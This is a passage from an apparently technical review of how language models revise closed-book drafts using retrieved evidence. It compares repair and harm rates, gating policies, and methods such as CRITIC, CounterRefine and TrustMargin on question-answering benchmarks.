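Gou and colleagues also report results, marked with an asterisk, in which CRITIC corrected only the wrong drafts. In this oracle setting, revision cannot make a correct answer wrong, so the scores are upper bounds. ChatGPT reaches 69.6% on AmbigNQ this way, compared with 62.0% when CRITIC revises every draft.

Those two scores let us estimate the repairs and harms that the researchers didn't list. The models always picked the most probable next token, so the wrong drafts should have received much the same revisions in both runs. If they did, CRITIC repaired 17.8% of all drafts (69.6 − 51.8) and harmed 7.6% (69.6 − 62.0), or 37% of the wrong drafts and 15% of the right ones. On TriviaQA, where the drafts were better, the same method gives estimates of 8.0% repaired and 5.8% harmed, so the harms cancelled most of the gain from repairs. If the system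 also used the correct answers to stop between rounds, these estimates are somewhat too high.

In another comparison, the researchers had the models write several fresh answers from memory and used the correct answers to pick the best one. ChatGPT gained an average of 9.2 points over its drafts this way, against 12.5 for CRITIC in the oracle setting. On TriviaQA the fresh answers beat CRITIC (82.0% against 80.9%). ChatGPT could therefore get nearly three quarters of CRITIC's oracle gain without using a search engine or seeing its draft, as long as the correct answers were used to choose among its attempts.

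### Re-solving, scaffold and content

CRITIC's design does not show what the draft itself contributes. Ning and colleagues measured this in the experiment where Gemini Flash reviewed GPT-4o-mini's drafts on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They ran four conditions and divided the gain from the second pass into three effects.

| Condition | Accuracy on GPQA (%) |
|---|---|
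| GPT-4o-mini drafts an answer | 33.3 |
| Gemini Flash revises the draft | 87.4 |
| Gemini Flash answers without seeing a draft | 89.9 |
| Gemini Flash revises a placeholder | 90.4 |

re-solving = 89.9 − 33.3 = +56.6

scaffold = 90.4 − 89.9 = +0.5

content = 87.4 − 90.4 = −3.0

Re-solving is the part of the gain that the second model achieves on its own. The scaffold effect comes from being asked to review something and having text in the form of an answer to work on. The content effect comes from what the draft says. The three add up to the gain of 54 points, and here re-solving accounts for all of it.

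The content effect could be due to chance. Only the questions on which the two conditions disagree matter here. Gemini Flash was right only with the real draft on four questions and only with the placeholder on ten. If the draft made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

The placeholder consisted of two vague sentences and an answer letter that a fixed rule assigned without regard to the question, so the letter was wrong about three times in four. A strong model can probably ignore a wrong letter, but a weaker one may not. An experiment on short factual answers could avoid the problem with a placeholder that names no answer.

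Drafts helped when the roles were reversed. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone, 30.8% when it revised a placeholder, and 57.6% when it revised Gemini Flash's drafts, so the content effect was +26.8 points. But 89.9% of those drafts were already correct, so GPT-4o-mini's revisions lowered the score by 32 points.

Each of these experiments used two different models and no retrieval. When the same model writes and revises the answer, as in most retrieve-and-revise systems, the re-solving effect should be close to zero on average.

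The method carries over because an experimenter can put the same evidence into every second-pass prompt, where it takes the place of the stronger model. In the invented example, giving the model the passages without a draft adds 16 points to the draft-only score, the review request adds 1, and the content of the draft takes away 3. The earlier split into second look, extra text and new information gives the same total gain of 14 points and shows where the gain came from. This split shows whether the draft was worth keeping in the prompt.

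The size of the draft's effect doesn't carry over to revision with evidence. Evidence may weaken the effect by giving a model grounds to reject a bad draft, or the draft may lead the model to the one sentence in the evidence that agrees with it. The drafts' accuracy made so much difference when the roles were reversed, which suggests that experimenters should report the effect separately for right and wrong drafts.

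Placeholders helped far more on programming problems than on science questions. Gemini Flash solved 43.1% of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench when it answered directly, 78.1% when it revised GPT-4o-mini's real drafts, and 86.0% when it revised a placeholder, usually an empty program with a comment saying that it had no content. Ning and colleagues suspect that a placeholder shaped like a program leads the model to write a complete submission that reads its input and prints its output in the expected way. If so, much of this gain comes from presenting solutions that the model could already find in the expected form.

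### When a readable answer counts as a correction

The same thing can happen on knowledge questions. A program usually marks the answers, which it must first find in the model's free text. If the model reaches its length limit before stating its choice, or states it in an unexpected form, the program marks the answer wrong. A second pass that produces a readable answer then counts as a repair even if the model's choice never changed.

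Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens when models review their own answers without evidence. They divided each change in accuracy as follows:

change in accuracy = content change + format gains − format losses

The content change counts only questions where the program could read both the draft and the revised answer. A format gain is an unreadable draft followed by a readable, correct answer, and a format loss is a readable, correct draft followed by an unreadable answer.

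On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights appeared to gain 14.5 points by reviewing its answers, but 13.8 of those points were format gains and only 0.7 were a content change. Tencent's much larger Hy3 appeared to gain 27.5 points with zero content change, although the program could read both answers on only about half of the questions.

The effect can also make revision look harmful. Chen and colleagues first used prompts that often led models to run out of space, and a small Qwen model's MMLU score fell 5.3 points when it reviewed its answers. With better prompts, the same model gained 8.0 points. Nearly all of the difference arose because the unreadable answers were mostly in the second pass with the original prompts and mostly in the first pass with the better ones.

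When a readable answer follows an unreadable one, the model may still have changed its mind. To check, the researchers kept the models' original reasoning and forced them to end it with a valid answer. This removed most of the apparent gains. For the 9-billion-weight model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, but not as far as 0.7. Some of the remaining gain may be real correction, or being forced to answer may have given the model another useful attempt. In another check, the researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the end of some unreadable maths answers and let the model finish the sentence. It gave the right answer 63.5% of the time, while two full rounds of review had recovered 19.2%.

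Closed-book TriviaQA was the exception. A 4-billion-weight model gained 3.3 points there, 3.0 of them from changes in content. The 9-billion-weight model gained 0.8 points, or three questions out of 400. Short factual answers are easy for a program to read, so there was little formatting to repair, and the models changed more than a tenth of their answers. This is a small piece of evidence that a second look can help a model recall facts, and it fits the modest gains that CRITIC made without search.

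Chen and colleagues didn't test retrieval, but a study with retrieval runs the same risk. If the draft is a paragraph of reasoning and the revision prompt asks for a few words, the revised answers will be easier to mark. Comparing revised answers with the draft doesn't remove this problem, but comparing revision with evidence to revision without it does, if both conditions ask for the same form of answer and produce about as many unreadable answers.

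In CRITIC, a rough check suggests that most of ChatGPT's gain from search on AmbigNQ came from different answers rather than from trimming surplus words. Exact match gives no credit for a right name inside a longer phrase, whereas F1 gives partial credit, so trimming should raise exact match much more than F1. With search, exact match rose by 10.2 points and F1 by 10.6. The simplest safeguard is to report how many answers the marking program couldn't read in each condition. Using a model that judges answers in any wording would make that number small.

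### Evidence that brings out a stored fact

A retrieved passage can also raise accuracy without giving the model new information, by helping it recall a fact it had learned but failed to retrieve on its own. If passages mostly work this way, longer thinking might produce the same gain without a search, and a gain on well-documented facts won't predict how much search helps with facts the model never learned.

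A passage can have this effect even if it doesn't contain the answer. In the storage test by Calderon and colleagues, models given the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words, recalled many facts that they couldn't recall from a plain question. A search engine could easily return a passage like that.

In a more direct test, Gekhman and colleagues took the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash had written about a question, extracted its facts, and deleted every statement that gave the answer. They then switched thinking off and asked the question again with the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name when it answered directly and named the seventh king when given the meaningless text. With a list of the earlier kings, it named the tenth correctly.

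The list of facts may sometimes have revealed the answer. The researchers deleted only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear in another fact. These facts also came from the model itself, not from a search engine. But accurate facts seem to work better. When every fact in the model's reasoning was correct, 41.4% of its final answers to the SimpleQA questions were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap exists because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Retrieved passages should contain fewer false statements than a model's recollections, so they may prompt recall better.

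The neutral-passage condition uses text on the topic and is meant to measure the effect of having any text present, but that text may also help the model recall the answer. An experimenter can add a condition with unrelated text of the same length. The difference in results between the topical and unrelated text then measures how much the topic prompts recall, together with any difference in how much the two texts distract the model.

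Even so, a passage that states the answer might supply new information or repeat something the model had already stored. To help distinguish these cases, the experimenter can first ask each question many times without documents, say 100, and group the questions by whether the model answers them correctly most of the time, occasionally or never. The experimenter then runs the evidence conditions and measures the gain in each group. Gains on questions that the model never answered correctly are the best evidence of new information. Gains on questions that it sometimes answered correctly may come from better recall or just from a luckier attempt.

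The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets a fact right 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated sampling can therefore detect facts that a single draft would almost always miss.

Repeated sampling can also make a model appear to know facts it doesn't. A model that knows roughly when somebody lived will eventually hit the right birth year by spreading its guesses over a few decades. The method is useless on yes-or-no questions and needs questions whose answers are hard to guess. It also helps to compare how often the right answer and the most common wrong one appear, since a model that is only guessing would not be expected to produce the right answer more often.

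The experimenter should also sample with thinking switched on, if the model allows it, because the weights can hold facts that seem to be missing even after many direct answers. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, and the advantage often persisted or grew as the number of attempts rose to 100. For Qwen3-32B on the SimpleQA questions, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

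Models fail to produce some stored facts even then. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates and had a small classifier score them all, using the model's internal state as it processed each one. On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in any of its 1,000 answers. The researchers had trained the classifier on other questions, so it couldn't simply have memorised the answers.

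Sampling gives only a lower limit on what a model has stored, so some of the questions it never answers correctly will be about stored facts. Questions about events after the model's training data ended avoid this problem. For older facts, the storage test by Calderon and colleagues takes less computation than drawing thousands of samples, because it uses eight attempts at each task. It seems to sort facts sensibly, since thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that failed the test, a much smaller share than it recovered of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly.

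None of the CRITIC experiments sorted questions in this way, so ChatGPT's 6.8-point gain on AmbigNQ is an upper limit on the gain from new facts found by search. Some of it may come from facts the model already stored. This concern has grown since 2023 because the usual question sets draw heavily on Wikipedia, and the strongest models now store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested.

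### Taking the evidence away

A different kind of test removes part of the evidence a system already has. If the answer depends on a passage, it should change when the passage is removed. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, tested Qwen-3 8B this way on 200 HotpotQA questions. The model read five passages and answered. The researchers then picked one passage, usually one that the model reported using and that came from an article needed for the answer, and deleted it, replaced it with a passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy.

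| Evidence | Qwen-3 8B, right answers (%) | GPT-5.2, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five passages | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| One passage deleted | 28.5 | 48.0 |
| One passage replaced | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| One passage duplicated | 58.5 | 67.0 |

Replacing a passage hurt accuracy about as much as deleting it. This works like a neutral-passage control for a single piece of evidence, and it suggests that the original passage helped because of its content. The kind of replacement made no difference in a run of about 99 questions, where Qwen-3 8B got 35.4% right whether the new passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage.

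Without any passages, Qwen-3 8B got 22.0% right, so losing one passage out of five removed most of the benefit of retrieval. This exaggerates the importance of a typical passage, which matters less than one the model has just cited. The instructions also exaggerate the effect, because Jain and Vedam told the model to answer only from the passages, which discourages it from using its memory. When they removed the article on a Kansas county, the model stopped giving the county's population and answered "Unknown". A system that had first drafted a closed-book answer could have returned to that draft.

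The test in CUE-R is easy to adapt to self-correction, although CUE-R itself involves no draft or revision. The experimenter keeps the draft fixed, lets the system revise it with all the evidence, and then repeats the revision with one passage removed. If a corrected answer becomes wrong again, the correction depended on that passage. If it stays right, the model may have re-solved the question, or another passage may have supplied the same fact.

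The second possibility is a real obstacle. On 51 questions where the model had at least two of the necessary passages, deleting one lowered the average F1 by about 0.2, and deleting two lowered it by 0.49. On seven of these questions, deleting either passage alone did no harm, but deleting both made the answer wrong. One of the seven asked about a book series that the model could identify from either of two articles. Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary, though they seem more like substitutes. On the web, where many pages repeat the same fact, deleting one passage at a time could make every passage look unnecessary.

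Deleting a passage also can't show whether it gave the model a new fact or prompted the model to recall one it already knew, because the answer would disappear in both cases. The experimenter still needs the closed-book samples to tell which happened.

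## When should a system keep its draft, revise it, or answer afresh?

A system with a closed-book draft and retrieved passages can return the draft, revise it using the passages, or ignore it and answer again from the passages, as standard RAG does. The best choice depends on how often each option corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong.

### How often revision repairs and harms

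In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer 25,870 test questions from memory. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, with more than half from PopQA. A search fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question. The same model then received the question, its draft and the passages, and was told to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the draft and the revision against the same accepted answers, which gives a repair rate and a harm rate for each setup.

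The researchers compared dense search, keyword search, and keyword search with reranking, in which a second model rescored the top 100 keyword results and kept the best five. The drafts were right 47.38% of the time.

| Search | Repaired (% of all) | Harmed (% of all) | Right after revision (%) | Share of wrong drafts repaired | Share of right drafts harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 9.32 | 3.05 | 53.65 | 17.7% | 6.4% |
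| Keyword | 10.58 | 3.33 | 54.63 | 20.1% | 7.0% |
| Keyword, reranked | 13.42 | 3.06 | 57.75 | 25.5% | 6.5% |

Revising every draft raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but it also made about one in fifteen correct drafts wrong. Ranking the passages better fixed more wrong drafts and hardly changed the number of correct drafts that became wrong.

Reranking reduced the number of right drafts paired with five passages that all lacked the answer, from 3,309 with keyword search to 1,992. But revision harmed 21.1% of these drafts after reranking, compared with 16.6% before. The reranker may favour passages that look like answers but concern something else, or the questions it can't help with may be harder. When at least three passages contained the right answer, revision harmed under 3% of right drafts with every kind of search.

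An independent annotator labelled 480 pairs of drafts and revisions without knowing which was which. On the 470 pairs with clear labels, revision repaired 8.5% and harmed 5.7%. The automatic grader's rates on the same pairs were similar (7.9% and 5.5%), so it doesn't seem to have been lenient. The sample probably contained more harmful revisions than usual by chance, since both harm rates are well above the 3% in the full test.

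### How revision spoils a right draft

When asked to name Henry VIII's second wife, Llama correctly drafted Anne Boleyn. The top passage, about the film *The Private Life of Henry VIII*, mentioned the execution of his second wife, Anne Boleyn, followed by his marriages to Jane Seymour and a German princess, Anne of Cleves. Llama changed its answer to Anne of Cleves, even though the passage confirmed its draft.

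In other cases the passages were about the wrong thing. Asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship, Llama correctly answered 1947. The search returned articles on the team's 2015–2018 seasons, and Llama changed its answer to 2015. On a question about the screenwriter of *The Terminal*, passages about *The Terminator* led the model to change its correct answer, Sacha Gervasi, to William Wisher Jr.

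These examples seem typical. In 78–86% of the harms, depending on the search, the new wrong answer appeared in the passages. In just over half of the harms on PopQA, the model took a name from the passages even though none had the question's subject as its title or contained a known right answer. RARR's agreement check is supposed to prevent such edits, but it depends on the model reading the passage correctly.

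### Why confidence in the draft is not enough

A system can reduce the risk of replacing correct answers with wrong ones by revising only the drafts it is unsure of. If it knew for certain which drafts were wrong, as in an oracle setting, it could revise only those and leave every correct answer intact. When its estimates are uncertain, the best choice also depends on how likely the revision is to fix a wrong draft or make a correct one wrong.

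The earlier formula for the change in accuracy also applies to a single question if probabilities replace shares. Let p be the probability that the draft is right, r the probability that revision repairs it if it is wrong, and h the probability that revision harms it if it is right. Revision is worthwhile when p < r / (r + h).

Suppose the model is 60% confident in each of two drafts. For the first, the search has found an article about the exact subject of the question, so r, the chance that revision corrects a wrong draft, might be 0.5, and h, the chance that it spoils a right one, might be 0.02. Revision then adds about 0.19 to the chance of a right answer. For the second, the search has found an article about a film with a similar name, so r might be 0.02 and h 0.2, and revision subtracts about 0.11. The system should therefore revise the first draft and keep the second, even though the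 model is equally confident in both.

In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this rule to questions about company finances. They measure the share of required information missing from a draft and revise when it exceeds d / (f + d), where f is the average share of missing information that a revision recovers and d is the average share of correct information that it damages. On FinQA, a set of numerical questions, f was 6.8% and d was 8.1%, so revision was worthwhile only when the draft was missing more than about 54% of what it needed. On FinRank, which tests whether answers rest on the right passage, the threshold was 40%.

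Their thresholds use averages for a whole question set and model, so they can't distinguish a question with good evidence from one with misleading evidence. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tried to predict the effect on each question separately.

### Predicting repairs and harms

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues generated a draft and a revision for about 135,000 training questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and graded both. Each question therefore had a known outcome: a repair, a harm, or no change in correctness. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the outcome from the question, the draft and the passages, before the system writes any revision. The trained policy scores each question as follows:

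score = probability of repair − probability of harm

The system revises if the score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose using separate questions. For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way to predict only whether the draft was right. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Rule | Dense | Keyword | Keyword, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
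| Revise every draft | 53.65 | 54.63 | 57.75 |
| Revise drafts that seem wrong | 54.23 | 55.74 | 58.51 |
| Revise when repair seems likelier than harm | 54.91 | 55.96 | 58.84 |
| Perfect choice between draft and revision | 56.70 | 57.96 | 60.81 |

The policy gained 1.10 to 1.33 points over revising every draft, or 36–41% of what a perfect choice would gain. With dense search, it revised 39% of the drafts, including 96% of those that revision would repair and 46% of those it would harm. Blocking the other harmful revisions added about 1.6 points, and missing a few repairs lost about 0.4. Across the three kinds of search, the policy still applied 38–46% of the harmful revisions, though it kept the draft answer Anne Boleyn.

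Judging the draft alone gave most of the gain. Predicting repairs and harms as well added only 0.23 to 0.68 points, and the difference was statistically significant across training runs only with dense search. Training mattered much more. When the researchers asked the untrained model whether its draft was correct and used the probability of "true" as its confidence, the best threshold sent 85–93% of drafts to revision, and accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points over revising every draft.

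The passages gave the policy most of its information. When the researchers retrained it with passages fetched for a different question, its gain fell to about 0.2 points. Without the draft, the gain was still 0.56 to 0.69 points. This fits the argument above, since whether a revision helps depends heavily on the evidence. It also suggests why so many harms got through. The policy is a fine-tuned copy of the model that misread the passages, and it probably misreads some of them in the same way.

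Such a policy helps little when a model rarely harms its own drafts. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B harmed only 1.2–1.6% of its drafts, and the policy added 0.12 to 0.19 points. OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, harmed 3.1–4.5%, and the policy added 1.2 to 2.7 points.

Similar rules for revision without evidence have had mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, trained gates that use features of the first answer, such as confidence scores, to decide whether the model should reconsider it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's first answers scored 80.8%. Its score fell to 72.3% when it reconsidered every answer and rose to 86.0% with the gate. But on a set of causal reasoning problems, reconsidering every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Comparing the gate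 only with the first answers would have missed this loss. Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the saved records don't fully document the setup of the runs.

### Answering afresh did better than revising

Everything so far assumes that the system must choose between the draft and a revision. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also had the model answer each question from the same passages without seeing the draft. They trained a model to estimate, from the question, draft and passages, how likely each of the three answers was to be right, and the system returned the answer with the highest estimate. The table shows accuracy in percent.

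| Rule | Llama, dense | Llama, keyword | Llama, reranked | OLMo, dense | OLMo, keyword | OLMo, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every draft | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Revise every draft | 53.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Always use standard RAG | 49.1 | 50.5 | 55.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.6 |
| Choose draft or revision | 55.0 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 48.8 |
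| Choose draft or standard RAG | 57.1 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 47.5 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Choose among all three | 56.9 | 58.3 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 53.3 |

Choosing between the draft and the standard RAG answer scored higher than choosing between the draft and its revision, by about two points for Llama and four or more for OLMo. It scored higher on all three question sets. For OLMo with reranking, even answering every question with standard RAG did slightly better than the learned choice between draft and revision.

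The Llama result is surprising because its standard RAG answers were less accurate than its revisions. The researchers explain that standard RAG fails on different questions from the draft. The revision usually repeats the draft, so it tends to be wrong when the draft is, and having both adds little. Standard RAG gets many questions wrong that the model could already answer, but the system can recover those by keeping the draft. Standard RAG also correctly answers more of the questions that the draft got wrong than the revision does, and only those questions can raise the score of a system that already has the draft.

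The table of perfect choices shows how large this effect is. With dense search, a perfect choice between Llama's draft and its revision would score 56.7%, while the actual, error-prone choice between the draft and standard RAG scored 57.1%. For Llama, the actual choice led by 0.3 to 0.4 points in all three setups, though the lead shrank to within sampling error when a different model graded the answers. For OLMo, the published figures imply a lead of 2.4 to 3 points. Predicting repairs and harms more accurately could not close that gap if the revisions stayed the same.

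Offering the revised answer as a third option didn't help either. With dense search, the revised answer was the only correct one on 181 of Llama's 25,870 questions, and the system chose it on about 23 of them. Letting the system choose revised answers produced about 80 corrections and 118 new errors.

The prompts account for part of the contrast. The revision prompt told the model to keep its draft when in doubt, while the standard RAG prompt told it to treat the evidence as authoritative when it clearly answered the question. The researchers therefore tried a neutral revision prompt that asked only which answer the evidence supported best. Llama's revisions became slightly less accurate, but the score from always choosing the better of the draft and the revision rose by about half a point. This was about the same as the score actually achieved by choosing between the draft and the standard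 RAG answer, so a revision system would need perfect judgement to match it.

The draft was still useful, since always using standard RAG scored 4 to 8 points lower than choosing between the RAG answer and the draft. The closed-book answer therefore seems more useful as an alternative to the retrieved answer than as text for the model to edit. Similarly, the stronger model that Ning and colleagues tested on science questions did slightly better without the weaker model's draft.

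These experiments used short questions, a single Wikipedia collection, and open models with at most 20 billion parameters. Stronger models may make better use of a draft, and correcting one wrong date in a long answer makes more sense than replacing the whole answer.

### Choosing between two finished answers

A system can also choose between the draft and the standard RAG answer without any training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, have the model write both answers and then use its own token probabilities to compare them. Their score adds two margins:

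score = memory margin + 0.5 × evidence margin

The memory margin is the RAG answer's average log-probability per token minus the draft's, with the model given only the question. It is usually negative because the draft is the model's preferred answer from memory. A strongly negative margin means the RAG answer is implausible based on the model's memory.

The evidence margin compares the RAG answer with the draft by how much the question adds to the evidence for each. For each answer, the method takes the average log-probability given the question and the passages, and subtracts the average log-probability given the passages alone. A name that appears throughout the passages is probable even without the question, so the subtraction stops the system from favouring it for that reason alone. The system returns the RAG answer if the margin exceeds −1.5 and the draft otherwise.

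Xu and colleagues tested three Llama models on 2WikiMultihopQA and on CWQA, a set of complex web questions. Retrieval helped Llama 3.1 8B on 2WikiMultihopQA but hurt it on CWQA. Its average F1 across the two sets was 37.3 for the drafts, 36.3 for standard RAG and 42.6 for TrustMargin. Perfect choices would have given an F1 of about 50.2, so TrustMargin achieved 41% of the possible gain over the drafts. It achieved 25% for the smallest model, which has 1 billion weights.

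This is separate evidence that draft and RAG answers complement each other, since it comes from other question sets and a different method of choosing between the answers. But the system has to write both answers every time and, like FLARE, needs access to the model's token probabilities.

### Searching with the draft as a hypothesis

If standard RAG answers are worth having, a system can use one as its draft and try to improve it with a second search, as in *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026). That system first searches the web with the question, and its model writes a short draft from up to five snippets, so the draft is already a standard RAG answer rather than a closed-book one.

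CounterRefine then treats the draft as a hypothesis and searches for evidence that bears on it. It searches with the original question again, then with the question and the draft together. For questions that ask who, where, when, which year or how many, it also searches with the draft alone. Each search returns up to five snippets, which the system adds to the first set.

When asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, one system drafted the answer Collin Roesler. It then searched with that name, found a list of recipients that gave Annick Bricaud for 2018, and changed its answer to her. A wrong answer is often close to the right one in a list or timeline, so searching for it can lead to the page that corrects it. Such a search may instead return text that repeats the error, so RARR leaves the draft answer out of its search questions. CounterRefine searches both with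 and without the draft answer.

The model then reads the question, the draft and all the snippets. It must output KEEP or REVISE, a short answer, and one piece of supporting evidence. If it chooses KEEP, the draft stands. If it chooses REVISE, a validator made of fixed rules, with no language model involved, rejects the change in any of these cases:

- The new answer is empty, unresponsive or the same as the draft.
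- The question calls for yes or no, and the new answer is something else.
- The question asks for a name, and the new answer is too long or reads like a clause or description.
- The question asks for a date or number, and the new answer contains none.
- The model gave no supporting evidence.
- The new answer has too few words in common with that evidence.

When the validator rejects a revision, the system returns the draft. The validator's six rules catch careless changes, but they don't check whether the evidence supports the answer in the way the question requires. "Anne of Cleves" would pass all six because it is a short name that appears in the passage.

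Huang and Deng tested the system on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and both columns use the same model and search tool.

| Model | One search (the draft) | CounterRefine | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 5.8 |

In the Claude run, the system changed only 5.6% of the answers. It repaired 180 drafts, about 11% of the wrong ones, and harmed 8, about 0.3% of the right ones. In the Llama experiments, revision harmed 6–7% of right drafts. These harm rates aren't directly comparable because Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, the validator may have blocked some harms, and a draft written from search results is less likely to conflict with similar results later.

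Some repairs only made a vague answer precise. For example, when asked what year the Pakistani politician Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry joined the Muslim League, the system revised "1940s" to "1942". The harms that Huang and Deng describe resemble the Henry VIII case. When asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India, the system replaced the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, with the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. The evidence was about the government behind the appointment, but the question asked who formally made it.

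The first search left a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reports that a search version of GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90% on SimpleQA, compared with 73.1% for the best CounterRefine result. A stronger first search might have found many of the facts that the second search supplied, leaving fewer drafts to repair. The count of harms is also uncertain, because Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong labels among SimpleQA's official answers. A few wrong labels could noticeably change a count of 8, but not a count of 180.

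### A second search or a second look?

The SimpleQA experiment compares one search and one model call with three or four searches and two model calls, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching with the draft, having more snippets, or reconsidering the answer. The test conditions for separating evidence from reconsideration are meant to distinguish these effects.

Huang and Deng ran such a comparison on 300 HotpotQA questions, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

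| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Full CounterRefine | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| Second search with the original question only | 76.0 | 71.7 |
| No validator | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| No tidying of the new answer's form | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| Simple reconsideration | 74.7 | 72.0 |

Simple reconsideration, with the same number of model calls, did about as well as the full system, getting four fewer questions right with Claude and one more with GPT-5. Searching with the draft made no difference compared with repeating the original question.

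The test was poorly suited to showing a benefit from search. In this version of HotpotQA, each question comes with ten paragraphs, including the ones needed for the answer, and the first pass could already keep all ten, so the second search had little or nothing new to find. The result suggests that a second look at the same evidence can produce a gain of several points, which is a good reason to doubt that searching with the draft caused all of the gain on SimpleQA. The searches may still have helped there, because they could return new pages from the open web.

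Part of the HotpotQA gain may also come from changes in how the answers are worded. With Claude, exact matches rose by 6.0 points and F1 by only 2.2, and the two gains were in similar proportion with GPT-5. Trimming extra words from correct answers would produce this pattern. SimpleQA's official grader is a model that accepts different wordings, so this effect is probably smaller there.

Two more runs on SimpleQA would largely settle where CounterRefine's gain comes from. In one, the model would reread its first five snippets without searching again. In the other, it would receive as many additional snippets as CounterRefine collects, found without using the draft. If the first run matched CounterRefine, the gain would come from rereading. If only the second did, it would come from having more evidence, and searching with the draft would be unnecessary.

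### Directing the second look

Rereading the same evidence doesn't always help a model correct its draft. Guo and colleagues gave three open models financial questions with the documents needed to answer them, then had the models revise their drafts without further search. One draft had the right two figures from a company report but assigned each to the wrong column. When asked in general terms to check the draft, the model confirmed that both numbers appeared in the report and left the error in place.

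Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR) first has the model answer five yes-or-no questions about its draft, such as whether the draft omits something or attaches a figure to the wrong year. CAR uses the answers to estimate how much the draft is missing, and keeps the draft if the estimate is below the break-even threshold. Otherwise, it tells the model which relation to check and where to look, and allows only an addition or a small replacement.

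The table shows the share of initially missing information that each method recovered and the share of initially correct information that it damaged, averaged over the models and question sets. The versions of RARR and Chain-of-Verification tested here used the supplied documents instead of a search.

| Method | Recovered (%) | Damaged (%) | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| General check and revision | 8.1 | 6.7 | 3,417 |
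| Majority vote over three checks | 9.8 | 5.5 | 10,467 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7 | 4.8 | 11,960 |
| RARR | 13.8 | 2.4 | 8,240 |
| CAR | 14.6 | 2.1 | 5,343 |

RARR, which also makes small edits to specific claims, performed almost as well as CAR but used 50% more tokens. The general check damaged correct information at almost the same rate as it recovered missing information. On FinQA, where most drafts were already right, the check lowered accuracy for all three models.

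Limiting the size of the edit seems to matter at least as much as deciding whether to edit. On the 135 FinRank test questions, Qwen3-14B's drafts were right on 42, and CAR raised this to 48. When CAR repaired every draft instead of only those above the threshold, the model got 41 right. When the model could rewrite the whole answer, it got 37. The sample is small, but the order was the same with another model on FinQA's 1,147 test questions, where removing the limit on edits lowered the score by 4.0 points, removing the pointer to the relevant text lowered it by 2.7, and repairing every draft lowered it by 2.4.

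## Why can a wrong answer survive the right evidence?

A search corrects a wrong draft only if it finds a page that contains the answer and the model opens that page, uses what it reads there instead of repeating its draft, and then stops searching and answers. If any of these steps fails, the user gets no correction, and the final answer alone doesn't show which one it was.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) separated these failures by putting a model's own wrong answer back into the conversation and controlling the evidence the model then received.

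### Replaying a model's own mistake

The researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions whose makers marked which documents are relevant to each question and which contain the answer. Four open-weight models first answered every question from memory. They were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers saved its answer and later showed it to the same model as something already said. On one question, Nemotron answered David James when the right answer was the footballer Sol Campbell.

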